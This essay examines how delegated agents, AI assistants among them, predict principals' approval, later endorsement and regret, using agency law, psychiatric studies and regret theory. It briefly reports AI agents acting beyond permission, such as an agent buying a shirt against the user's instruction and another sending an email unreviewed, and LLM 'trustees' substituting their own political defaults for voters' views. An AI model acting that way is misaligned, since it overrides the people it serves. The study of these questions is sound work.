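# How agents acting for others predict later approval and regret

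## What an agent has to predict, and when the principal can judge

In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. For example, a lawyer settles a claim for a client, or a broker sells a flat for its owner. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential statement of American agency law, defines agency as a relationship in which both parties agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. Both must be persons, which excludes a computer program that books travel. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) states plainly that an AI agent is not an agent in law. In practice, though, its position is similar, and the term "delegated agent" covers any person or AI system that acts on a principal's behalf with some discretion.

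Agents have to predict what their principals want because they have discretion. A teaching example on Open Casebook, a site for legal textbooks, describes someone asked to repair a car's brakes. He hardly needs permission to pick up a half-inch socket, and he plainly doesn't have permission to open a laboratory for new braking technology. Ordering parts lies somewhere in between. The legal rule gives him authority to do whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as he reasonably understands them, so he has to judge what she wants. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes the same point about software. A user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail platform leaves nearly everything else unsaid, and the agent must work out the rest.

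So the agent guesses the principal's verdict. But the principal can give more than one verdict on the same act, so "she will approve" can mean several things.

### A flight cancelled overnight

A traveller goes to bed in a hotel with a ticket home for the next day. She has asked her assistant to look after the trip but has not mentioned spending money. At three in the morning, the airline cancels her flight. The last seat on another flight costs $600, is nonrefundable, and may be gone within minutes. The assistant buys it. By morning the airline has restored the first flight, so the traveller has two tickets and needs only one.

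The assistant could be a person or a program. In *Agentic AI turns searches to sales*, a Travel Weekly reporter describes having the AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser book a real flight on Southwest's website. The agent paused for confirmation before it paid, as the reporter had asked. In *Stranded on a Denver tarmac, Booking.com’s CEO envisions the AI*, Lake (2026) reports that Glenn Fogel, the chief executive of Booking.com, imagines a more proactive assistant that warns of a likely cancellation hours ahead and rebooks the whole trip after a single "yes". Both arrangements need a traveller who is awake to confirm. The assistant in the example can either disturb her sleep to ask or decide alone.

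### Four moments of judgement

The traveller can judge the purchase at four points, and she knows something different at each.

| Moment | What she knows | A verdict she might give |
|---|---|---|
| She gives instructions | Nothing about a cancellation | "Check with me before you spend much." |
| The agent acts | Nothing, since she is asleep; her verdict is what she would say if the assistant woke her and told her all it knew | "Yes, buy it." |
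| She first sees the result | The airline cancelled the flight and the assistant got the last seat | "Thank goodness." |
| She knows the consequences | The first flight is running and the $600 is gone | "I wish you had waited." |

She could give all four answers without being fickle. In the evening she was stating a general policy with no particular flight in mind, whereas at three o'clock the question would have been concrete and urgent. Only her information changed between when she first saw the new ticket and when she read the airline's notice. If the airline had left the flight cancelled, she would probably have ended up grateful for the same purchase, made on the same evidence.

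This matters for what the agent predicts. Take some invented numbers. The assistant puts the chance that the airline will restore the flight at one in ten. It thinks the traveller would approve of the purchase with probability 0.95 if the flight stays cancelled, and 0.3 if it does not. The probability that she approves once she knows everything is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885.

The probability that she will approve is about 95% when she has seen the new ticket but not the airline's notice, and 30% once she has read that the flight is running again. All of these are sound forecasts of "whether she will approve", but they aren't interchangeable. An assistant may be right to forecast 88.5% at three in the morning and still find the traveller annoyed at breakfast.

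In agency law, different legal consequences depend on different moments. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an agent has actual authority, the right to bind the principal, when he reasonably believes at the time he acts, based on what the principal has conveyed to him, that she wants him to do so. Later events don't affect this authority, so if the assistant had good grounds for its belief at three o'clock, it had authority even though the flight was later restored.

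Ratification is the principal's assent, after the fact, to something her agent did without authority, and it binds her as if he had held authority all along. DeMott's *Ratification* likens this power to an option, because the principal chooses whether to be bound when she already knows how the market has moved, while the other party has had to wait. If an assistant made a purchase without authority because a traveller's flight was cancelled, she could adopt the purchase if the flight stayed cancelled and disown it if it did not. Her choice would mostly reflect how things turned out, so it would be little help in judging whether the assistant had decided well.

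Ratification also requires the principal to know all the material facts, and a vague or open-ended expression of assent is not enough. DeMott illustrates this with *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without authority and ran off with the money. The client recovered the sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other side's insurer then argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the payment. The court would not accept this without further inquiry into the facts.

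A principal may even ratify an act she deplores, because refusing would leave her worse off. Similarly, a traveller may board the $600 flight only because she cannot return the ticket. Anyone who infers her opinion of the assistant's decision from her behaviour alone can easily mistake resignation for approval.

### Three ways to be wrong

Even after the assistant has settled on a moment, it can be wrong about the principal's preferences, her feelings, or what she has allowed. It can make any one of these errors without making the others.

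The simplest mistake is about her preferences. The assistant assumes she would pay $600 to get home on the planned day, when she would have been content to stay another night. This makes the purchase a bad one regardless of what the airline does later.

The assistant may also understand her preferences but mispredict her reactions. It knows that she would rather risk wasting $600 than risk being stranded, but it expects her to be furious for weeks if the money is wasted, so it doesn't buy the seat. In fact, she would have grumbled over breakfast and then forgotten about it. Psychologists call a prediction of how someone will feel about a future event an affective forecast. A bad forecast can lead an agent to act against preferences it understood.

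The remaining error is about permission, meaning what the principal has allowed before the agent acts, in words or by clear implication. The traveller may want the seat and be pleased to have it, but still object that nobody had said the assistant could spend her money. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports something close to this. Twenty computer science students carried out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it. The students rated its success at 3.70 out of 5, but their wish that it ask before acting averaged 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less on every other task. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

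The paper calls the students' reaction delegation regret, meaning they wished the agent had not acted without asking, even though the work was good. But the email received the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so the students may have wanted a check partly because they doubted the draft. The sample was also small and came from one university. Still, the student who had asked for the email to be sent is a hard case for any agent that takes instructions at face value.

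Permission is also different from access. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a hypothetical user who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent can buy one anyway, and does, because the user approved a standing connection to the shop weeks earlier. The connection still works at the checkout, where the shop can't see today's instruction. Similarly, if the traveller's assistant holds her card details, it can pay for the seat whether or not she has agreed to it. Software practitioners also draw this distinction. Based on interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

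Permission can also lapse without anyone withdrawing it. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an agent's authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer assent. If the airline had restored the flight at four o'clock and the assistant had bought the seat at five, even an explicit "rebook me if they cancel" would not have covered the purchase.

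### The medical surrogate

Much of the evidence on how well people predict for others comes from medicine. A surrogate, often a spouse or an adult child, makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. The patient may have named the surrogate in advance. If not, under the American Medical Association's ethics code, the physician turns to a family member or other close associate, in keeping with local law.

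Surrogates are supposed to use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the orthodox order of priority. If the patient left written instructions, the surrogate follows them. If not, she works out what he would have decided from his past choices and values. Only when there is too little evidence to do this, or when the patient has never been able to make such decisions, does she rely on his best interests, which usually means what a reasonable person would want in his place. As evidence of what the patient would have chosen, the American Medical Association lists his recorded preferences, his views about how life should be lived, the way he told his own life story, and his attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures.

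Substituted judgement asks a surrogate to predict what the patient would decide at the moment of action, in these circumstances, if he had the capacity, not whether he will be glad afterwards. Her errors are hard to detect in practice because he often can't tell her later whether she was right. But when researchers give patients and their relatives the same hypothetical cases, the relatives often guess the patients' choices wrong, partly because they project their own wishes.

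Sometimes a patient is still conscious but her outlook has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who prizes her intellect and declares, while competent, that she does not want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect in that way and enjoys gardening and music. Letting her die would follow her earlier wishes, but keeping her alive would serve her present interests. Philosophers disagree about which should govern. Ronald Dworkin gives authority to the earlier self, because only she could run her life by her own convictions. Agnieszka Jaworska replies that a patient who still values things, such as her ties to her family, keeps her authority even if she needs help acting on those values. More information would not reconcile this patient's verdicts, because they differ through a change in her values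 rather than through learning something new, as the traveller's did.

### The AI agent

The other delegated agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own, connected to tools such as email, a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). Such an AI agent can buy the last seat for the traveller, while a chatbot would only tell the traveller about it.

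Developers of these systems have adopted the older vocabulary. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, principals are those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They include the company, businesses that build products on the model, and users. The traveller would be a user, and the example concerns her verdict. Anthropic asks the model to attend to what a user wants right now, the goal behind the request, and standards she would not think to mention. For the traveller, these might be a seat, getting home, and not having to fly through three airports. The document also describes acceptable reliance on the model as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", a demanding standard that does not specify when she reflects.

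An agent can learn the principal's verdict by asking for it. An approval prompt shows the user the action the agent is about to take and waits for her to allow or refuse it. This collects the principal's own judgement at the moment of action, but in practice people stop reading the prompts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, but when the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of them refused it. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have by default used an automated check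 in place of most prompts. Where the user is no longer asked, the check has to predict whether she has authorised the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* stresses that this is a narrower question than whether the action serves her goal.

Human verdicts also shape the model before it ever meets a user. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's outputs and mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to these choices, so that it gives each output a score *r*. In the usual version the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

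P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

A rater is equally likely to prefer either of two outputs with equal scores, and has about an 88% chance of preferring one that leads by two points. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce outputs with high scores. The model learns to produce what raters tend to approve of when they look at it, usually soon after it appears. The rater is often a stranger to the person the model will later serve. A rater like this, given a record of the traveller's night that left out the airline's notice, would see a cancelled flight and an assistant that secured the last seat, and might well mark it as excellent work.

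## Whether later endorsement is the right thing to aim at

At breakfast the traveller knows what the airline did and what the ticket cost her. It is natural to think that her opinion now counts for more than anything she said the night before, and that a good assistant would have tried to earn it. On this view the thing to predict is later endorsement, meaning a principal's approval of an action once she knows its consequences. As an argument, it runs like this:

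1. An agent should serve the principal's considered judgement, not her passing wishes.
2. Her judgement is best informed after the event.
3. So the agent should do what she will later endorse.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion follows only if the person who judges afterwards cares about the same things as the person who was asleep, and if her verdict doesn't depend on which option the agent picked. Philosophers and psychiatrists argued about much of this in the 1970s, when discussing decisions that parents and doctors make for others.

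### Carter, Stone and the "thank you" theory

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, calls an act paternalistic when someone coercively interferes with a person mainly for that person's own good. Such an act appears to violate the person's right to be left alone, but people can waive their rights, so Carter justifies paternalism by the subject's actual consent. The subject can consent in advance, as when two friends agree that neither will let the other drive home drunk. Carter claims that the subject can also consent afterwards. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, a critical reply, quotes Carter's condition that after the interference the subject either consents explicitly or is disposed to consent if someone asks her or gives her a relevant piece of information.

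Aiming at later endorsement makes the person acted for the judge of the decision. A parent who keeps a child at the piano has to justify it by what the child will come to think, not by the parent's own love of music. Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that a parent's restrictions are a kind of wager that the child will later recognize they were wise. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) applies the idea to John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. An officer grabs the man because there is no time to warn him, and the man will almost certainly not mind once he hears about the bridge.

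The psychiatrist Alan Stone applied the idea to medicine in 1975. He argued that doctors may override a refusal of treatment only if the patient lacks the capacity to decide and the treatment is likely to help. A patient who recovers should then be glad that the doctors overrode the refusal, so the argument became known as the "thank you" theory. Unlike most moral theories, it includes a prediction that researchers can test by asking patients.

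### What patients said afterwards

Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 psychiatric patients within two days of their admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. About a third were there involuntarily. The researchers asked the patients whether they needed to be in hospital, and asked again some weeks after they had gone home. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, in *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*, ran a much larger study of involuntary patients in 11 European countries. They asked whether patients now found their admission right or wrong, on a scale from 0 to 10, and counted any answer above 5 as "right". The table also includes two groups of English patients.

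| Patients | Interviewed at the start | Interviewed again | Share endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania and Virginia, voluntary and involuntary | 433 | 270, some weeks after discharge | 52% of the 64 who had first said they did not need hospital |
| 11 European countries, involuntary | 2,326 | 1,809 after one month; 1,613 after three | 55% after one month; 63% after three |
| 22 English hospitals, involuntary | 778 | 396 after one year | 40% |
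| Maudsley Hospital, London, lacking capacity on admission | 115 | 94 after about a month | 83% of the 35 who had regained capacity; 41% of the 49 others who could answer |

The American result supports Stone less strongly than it first appears to. Thirty-three of the 64 doubters changed their minds, while only nine of the 198 patients who had accepted the need for hospital did so. But comparing 52% with 5% exaggerates the shift, because if patients had sometimes answered more or less at random, a large fraction of the smaller group would have changed their answers anyway. Noise alone would have moved about equal numbers in each direction, so the better comparison is 33 against nine. Overall, the share who saw a need for admission rose from 76% to 85%, a real but modest change. The theory is also chiefly about patients whom doctors admit against their will, and among the involuntary patients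 who had denied needing hospital, 61% still denied it.

Approval after three months ranged from 46% to 86% across the European sites, with England near the bottom and Slovakia at the top. Differences in diagnosis, symptoms and background did not explain the gap. Many patients chose the ends of the scale, with 24% rating the admission 10 out of 10 at that point and 13% rating it zero.

Patients dropped out of all these studies, and those who did may have been angrier than those who stayed. In the European study, the share endorsing would be 44% if everyone who dropped out before the three-month interview had disapproved, and 74% if they had all approved. For the English patients after a year, the range is 20% to 69%. The true shares are unlikely to be at either extreme, but the English figure can't show whether most patients approve. In both studies, about half of the eligible patients never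 gave a first interview.

The Maudsley figures bear most directly on Stone's theory, because before asking for each patient's verdict, the researchers checked whether the patient could now make such decisions. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 said that doctors had made the right decisions. But those 35 were probably mostly patients whom treatment had helped, and a doctor deciding on the day of admission does not know who they will be. Of all 94 patients the researchers saw again, 49 endorsed the decisions, just over half. If only competent patients' verdicts count, the approval rate will look high partly because successful treatment restores competence.

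Patients who came to approve of their admission also showed little gratitude for it. Gardner and colleagues found that patients' memories of coercion did not soften, and neither did their feelings about the admission. This is evidence against a general lift in mood as the reason for their approval, since better mood should have improved all of their answers. Among patients who at first doubted that they needed hospital, 44% of those who had felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 72% of the others. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a study across ten European countries, 58% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission three months later, compared with 65% of those who had not. The review *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a study in which 51% of committed patients said that their care had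 violated them as a person.

Gardner and colleagues interpret this using the work of the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who argued that later approval does not cancel the earlier refusal. If enough patients come to approve, however, it suggests that doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight. On this reading, later approval is evidence about whether the doctor judged well, but it does not turn coercion into consent.

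### Approving, being glad and not minding

Carter wanted later consent to justify the act, not just serve as evidence. Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how someone could give up a right after another person had already infringed it. Chwang replies that critics have mistaken consent for gratitude. If a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knew that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it, you can be glad that he did it and still demand that he pay for the bag. Conversely, you can consent to dinner at a friend's favourite restaurant while wishing you were going to yours. According to Chwang, consent requires not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or seek compensation. People can do this as easily after the event as before it.

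The distinction helps anyone predicting how a principal will judge a decision. An agent could correctly predict that the traveller will be happy with her seat and still not foresee her complaint that nobody had asked her.

Another difficulty is that the approval may never come. The patient might die in an accident the day after treatment, and it seems odd that this could make the treatment wrong. Chwang answers that we can judge acts either by how they turn out or by what the agent could reasonably expect, so long as we treat prior and later consent alike. If we judge by reasonable expectation, the accident doesn't count against the agent, and neither does a forged consent form that a surgeon relied on. Chwang accepts that this makes the justified expectation of consent, rather than the consent itself, what morally matters. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* takes a similar position.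 If the man on the bridge condemns the rescue, his objection makes it wrong to rescue him again, but the first rescue was still justified provided that nobody knew beforehand that he would object.

So the defensible version of Carter's view is about what the agent forecasts when it acts. This version avoids the problem of accidents, but it also shows a gap in the first premise. A refusal matters in itself, even if it is poor evidence of what someone will eventually think. Chwang considers a man who has sex with women who refuse, expecting them to approve afterwards, and concedes that in sexual matters a refusal at the time may outweigh approval given at any other time. The same can be true in much smaller matters. The students who wished that OpenClaw had asked before emailing a professor were objecting that they had lost the chance to decide, and a better email would not have changed that.

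### When the choice changes the judge

The second premise is that the principal is best informed after the event. She does know more then, but usually only about the outcome that occurred. The traveller is an exception, because she finds out what would have happened if the assistant had waited. A patient who recovers in hospital does not learn how she would have done at home. Some choices also change what the principal cares about, so she judges them afterwards with more information but by a different standard.

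Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a common inference: I will be glad I did this, so I should do it. The inference works well enough for deciding whether to do homework, but it fails for parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a treatment that would let him hear. If they decline, he will grow up deaf, they will love the person he becomes, and they may reasonably be glad that he is not someone very different. That doesn't mean they should decline, because their gladness will come from an attachment to the son they have by then, and that attachment gives them no reason now to bring about the life that would produce it. The example assumes that hearing would be better for him, which many deaf people dispute, but the inference would fail in the same way for any disadvantage that becomes part of someone's life.

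R. Jay Wallace makes a related point in *The View from Here* (2013) with the case of a girl who decides to have a baby at fourteen, when she is too young to look after a child well. Years later she loves her child, and that love commits her to affirming both the child's existence and the decision that made it possible. She therefore cannot wish on balance that she had waited, even though the decision was a bad one. In Wallace's account, a person can permanently affirm a past decision without thinking it justified, whatever else she learns.

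The same problem arises in choices that don't involve having a child. Suppose an agent accepts a job in Lisbon for its principal instead of one in Oslo. Ten years later she has a husband and friends in Lisbon and is glad of the choice. If the agent had picked Oslo, she would probably have had a different husband and different friends, and been glad of that choice too. If she is 90% likely to endorse either choice later, that likelihood doesn't help the agent decide between them. Worse, an agent that simply maximised later endorsement would favour whichever choice made her most attached to its results.

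One repair is to ask what she would think in each possible future, not just the one the agent intends to bring about. The man on the bridge would favour the same act in both futures. If the officer stops him, he approves; if the officer lets him go and he survives the fall, he wishes someone had stopped him. In the Lisbon case, she would favour whichever choice had been made, so the agent has to fall back on something else, such as what she wants now or which life would go better for her.

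L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) makes even this comparison harder by arguing that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change their priorities. Someone deciding whether to have a child therefore can't imagine her later point of view, and even if she could, it would be unclear why that view should overrule her present one. An agent with data on thousands of parents might well predict her satisfaction better than she could, but it would be predicting how satisfied she would be after her priorities had changed.

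Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is impossible to imagine in advance, and argues that even if it were, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what others tell her about its value. This is a good reply to the claim that she cannot know enough. Harman also considers the objection that parents who are asked whether having children was a good decision may instead report that they are glad their children exist. An agent that learns from people's reports of satisfaction faces the same problem.

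Later endorsement can also reflect ordinary adaptation. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research finding that after people choose something, they tend to value it more and what they turned down less, particularly if their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. A principal who gets a mediocre flat from her agent may grow fond of it. Her endorsement then partly measures her ability to make the best of things, and an agent could get a lot of endorsement for poor work. However, adaptation isn't always self-deception. Someone who loses the use of her legs and finds that her life is still good may have learned something she was wrong about before. It helps to ask whether the person would take the alternative if it became available today. If the principal would move out of the flat tomorrow if she could, she has got used to it but doesn't prefer it.

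People's later verdicts can also change. In an Irish study of people who had been admitted involuntarily, 72% at first said the admission had been necessary, but only 60% did a year after discharge. A third had changed their minds, mostly towards a less favourable view. The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff had asked how many such reversals a defender of later consent must respect. Chwang points out that people also vacillate before an act, and that nobody thinks this makes prior consent worthless. That is fair, but prior vacillation stops mattering when the agent has to act. Later vacillation can go on for decades, so a prediction that someone will endorse a decision is incomplete unless it specifies when.

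### Permission, presumed will and ratification in law

Courts have to decide who pays without waiting to see how anyone's values develop. American law distinguishes an agent's permission to act from the principal's later ratification, while the argument for later endorsement treats them as one. The American Law Institute's rules also limit what ratification can achieve. An owner cannot ratify an unauthorised sale of her house after it has burned down, because it would be unfair to hold the buyer to the bargain. And if a principal ratifies only to avoid a loss, she can be bound to the other party and still have a claim against her agent for putting her in that position.

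German law has detailed rules for someone who acts for another without a mandate. A standard example is a neighbour who finds a burst pipe while the owner is abroad. Under the German Civil Code, he must manage the matter as the owner's interests require, taking into account her actual or presumed will. Her presumed will is what she would want if someone could ask her. He must tell her as soon as he can and wait for her decision, unless delay would be dangerous. If taking on the repair served her interests and matched her actual or presumed will, she must reimburse his reasonable expenses.

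The neighbour's claim depends on the situation when he stepped in. If lightning destroys the house the next day, she still owes him the plumber's fee, even though the repair turned out to be useless. But if he should have realised that she would not want him to interfere, he is liable for the resulting damage even if he did the job carefully. Under the code, he is liable only for intent and gross negligence if he acts to avert an imminent danger. The owner's contrary wishes also don't count in a few cases, for example when someone meets a duty of hers that the public interest requires her to fulfil on time.

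If the neighbour's intervention did not match the owner's will, she can still approve it later, and he can then recover his expenses as if it had. But her approval is only an additional route to payment, and he is not at fault merely because she withholds it. For an agent who has to decide in the moment, presumed will is a better target than ratification. The agent needs the same knowledge of the principal for both, but with presumed will he predicts what she would say about the choice as it stands, before luck and attachment have influenced her answer.

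### Later endorsement as a constraint

Kanwal and Tran give later endorsement a mathematical form. They describe a person's dealings with an AI system as a series of steps from time 0 to a final time *T*. Each step includes the state of the world, the person's preferences θ, her beliefs, the system's action, and the way it presents her options. Together these make up a trajectory, τ. The system tries to improve its estimate of her well-being over the whole trajectory, but it may only use policies that satisfy certain constraints. The one for reflective endorsement is

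*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here *D* is her dissatisfaction with everything that happened, judged by the preferences she holds at time *T*. *D* is high when she would prefer some readily available revision of the trajectory. The tolerance ε is how much dissatisfaction the designer will allow.

Treating endorsement as a constraint rather than the goal handles the choice between Lisbon and Oslo well. If the principal would end up content in either city, both jobs satisfy the constraint, and the estimate of her well-being decides between them. The system gets no credit for making her more attached to either city. The paper adds constraints on conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values, errors in her beliefs, how far the system may shift her preferences, and closing off her options while it is unsure what she wants. Without the limit on shifting preferences, a system could satisfy the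 endorsement constraint by changing her mind.

The constraint is harder to apply to the traveller's ticket because it depends on what actually happens. With a small tolerance, the purchase passes if the flight stays cancelled and fails if the airline restores it, and the assistant cannot tell at three o'clock which will happen. The assistant would need a probabilistic constraint, for example that dissatisfaction must stay within the tolerance at least 85% of the time. Buying the seat would then pass if the traveller would mind the purchase only when the airline restored the flight, and the chance of that was one in ten.

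Someone also has to choose *T*. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on this choice, and suggest that one could instead require endorsement over a period. They discuss a stricter proposal by Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which a policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. This avoids picking one of her selves as the judge. But almost any action would draw an objection from some possible self, so Kanwal and Tran expect that the system would often do nothing under this rule. Their own framework has not yet been tested for this problem, since it leaves others to specify the measure of dissatisfaction and the tolerance.

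### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long distinguished two kinds of representative. A delegate votes as her constituents would, while a trustee votes for what she believes is good for them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models play both roles. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then asked four models to vote on each person's behalf. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a "yes" and a "no" would each serve the person over time and chose the vote with the higher total.

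In one version the model gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The total was

*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Take an invented policy that costs a voter something now and pays off later. Its scores for "yes" are 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70, and "no" scores 55 throughout. With α = 1, "yes" wins by 360 to 330. With α = 0.5, "no" wins by about 108 to 95. The voter and the forecasts are the same in both cases, so the vote turns entirely on how much weight the designer gives to her later self.

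The researchers used policies on which experts broadly agree, such as vaccination requirements for schools, and others on which they don't, such as immigration levels. They also recorded each model's default, meaning how it voted with no biography. On the contested policies, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards that default. GPT-4o's agreement with its own default rose from 63% as a delegate to 83% as a trustee. Across the four models, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The votes of imaginary Republicans moved furthest, matching the default on contested policies 19% of the time under delegates and nearly 62% under trustees. The votes of imaginary Democrats moved slightly away from it.

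On the five policies where experts agree, trustees usually came closer to the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues present this as a benefit that comes with the bias, but their design cannot separate the benefit from the bias. Every model's default opinion already matched the experts on all five policies, so a trustee that voted its own opinion would have produced the same improvement. A fairer test would use questions where the experts are right and the model's default is wrong. The smallest OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, did worse as a trustee on these policies, mainly because its answers about tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

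The models are old by now, and the voters were invented, so nobody could check even the delegates' predictions against real votes. A more basic problem would remain with new models and real people, because an agent that aims at someone's judgment far in the future gets very little correction from that person. A trustee's score is the model's estimate of what will be good for someone over thirty years, and no principal has yet lived through those years and said whether she agrees. When the votes cast for imaginary Republicans move toward the model's own, the change may reflect something real Republicans would eventually accept, or the model's politics may have replaced theirs.

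## Regret about the outcome, the decision and the delegation

An agent can learn more easily from a principal's verdict if it comes the next morning rather than thirty years later. But "I wish you had waited" is ambiguous. The traveller may be sorry that the airline changed its plans, think the assistant chose badly, or mind that it spent her money without waking her.

Outcome regret is wishing that things had turned out differently. The traveller feels it when she learns that her first flight is running and the $600 is gone. She can feel it and still think the assistant was right to buy the seat.

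Decision regret is the judgment that the choice was wrong given what the agent could have known at the time. Suppose the airline had announced at two o'clock that it was looking for a replacement crew, and the assistant never read the notice. The traveller would have grounds for decision regret even if the airline found no crew and the new seat got her home.

Delegation regret, like the OpenClaw students' wish that the agent had asked before sending the email, can arise even when everything goes well. Suppose the flight stays cancelled, the assistant has bought the only seat left, and the traveller would have agreed to the price. She may still wish it had woken her, because it was her money and her decision.

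An assistant that hears only the complaint can easily learn the wrong lesson. If the traveller is sorry only about the $600, the assistant should do the same thing next time. If she wanted to be woken, better forecasts of what airlines do won't help. The assistant could ask her whether she would want the same choice again given the same information, and separately whether it should have woken her.

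Psychologists mostly study the regret people feel about their own choices, which usually comes with self-blame. A principal's regret about an assistant's decision is closer to blaming someone else, although she may also blame herself for trusting the assistant. Findings about people's regret over their own choices may therefore not fully apply to her.

### Regret without feelings

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs improve with experience, uses "regret" for a quantity that involves no emotion. It is the shortfall between what an agent earned and what the best available policy would have earned over the same *T* decisions:

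Regret = max over π of Σ *r*ₜ(π) − Σ *r*ₜ(*a*ₜ).

Here π is a policy, *r*ₜ(π) is the reward it would have earned at decision *t*, *a*ₜ is the action the agent took, and both sums run from 1 to *T*.

Suppose that getting home on the planned day is worth $700 to the traveller, and that she faces the same choice on 100 nights. On ten of them the airline restores the flight. Buying the seat for $600 leaves her $100 better off than being stranded, whatever the airline does, so an assistant that always buys earns her $10,000. One that always waits earns her $700 on each of the ten nights when the flight is restored, or $7,000. If these are the only policies available, always waiting has a regret of $3,000 and always buying has none. Yet if the assistant always buys, there will still be ten mornings when she has paid for a seat she didn't need.

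### When the rejected option affects the value of the result

Standard expected utility theory values each possible result by itself and weights it by its probability. In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed that a result's value also depends on what the rejected option would have brought. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bell observed that someone who learns that another choice would have been better may feel a sense of loss and may be willing to pay to avoid it.

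In Loomes and Sugden's version, the value of getting *x* when the other option would have brought *y* is

*m*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*) + *R*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)).

The term *u*(*x*) is the value of the result without any comparison. *R* subtracts from that value when the other option would have been better, and it can add an amount, called rejoicing, when the other option would have been worse. The person chooses the option with the higher expected *m*.

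In the flight example, suppose the dollar values are the same and there is a one in ten chance that the airline restores the flight. Ignoring rejoicing, suppose also that missing out on *d* dollars gives the traveller *d*²/500 units of regret, so that regret grows faster than the amount missed. If the assistant waits and the flight stays cancelled, she has missed out on $100 and has 20 units of regret. If it buys and the airline restores the flight, she has missed out on $600 and has 720 units.

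| Choice | Flight stays cancelled (90%) | Airline restores it (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, ignoring regret | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait, ignoring regret | 0 | 700 | 70 |
| Buy, counting regret | 100 | −620 | 28 |
| Wait, counting regret | −20 | 700 | 52 |

Regret reverses the choice only because it grows faster than the amount she missed. If regret were proportional to that amount, it would widen the gap between the options without changing which one was better.

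An assistant should take this into account if the traveller really would suffer that much, because the suffering counts against the purchase. But the result depends on the size of *R*. If *R* is halved, buying wins again, by 64 to 61. An assistant that estimated her regret at twice its true size would therefore leave her stranded when buying was the better choice.

Regret also depends on what she learns about the rejected option. Unlike the traveller, someone whose assistant picks one hotel over another usually never learns what the other was like. In the experiments in *The One That Got Away*, participants were more likely to feel regret when they did not see the result of the option they had turned down than when they did, apparently because they imagined it as better than it was. An agent that keeps quiet about the alternatives may therefore not spare its principal regret.

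### How well people forecast their own regret

Gilbert, Morewedge, Risen and Wilson (2004) compared the regret people expected with the regret they reported. In one study, students tried twice to order household products by price, then chose one attempt to enter for a prize. They expected to feel much more regret if the attempt they had rejected was correct than if both were wrong, but students whose rejected attempt was correct felt no such extra regret. Subway passengers likewise overestimated how much they would regret narrowly missing a train. The researchers suggested that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise, so those who pay to avoid regret may be buying protection they don't need.

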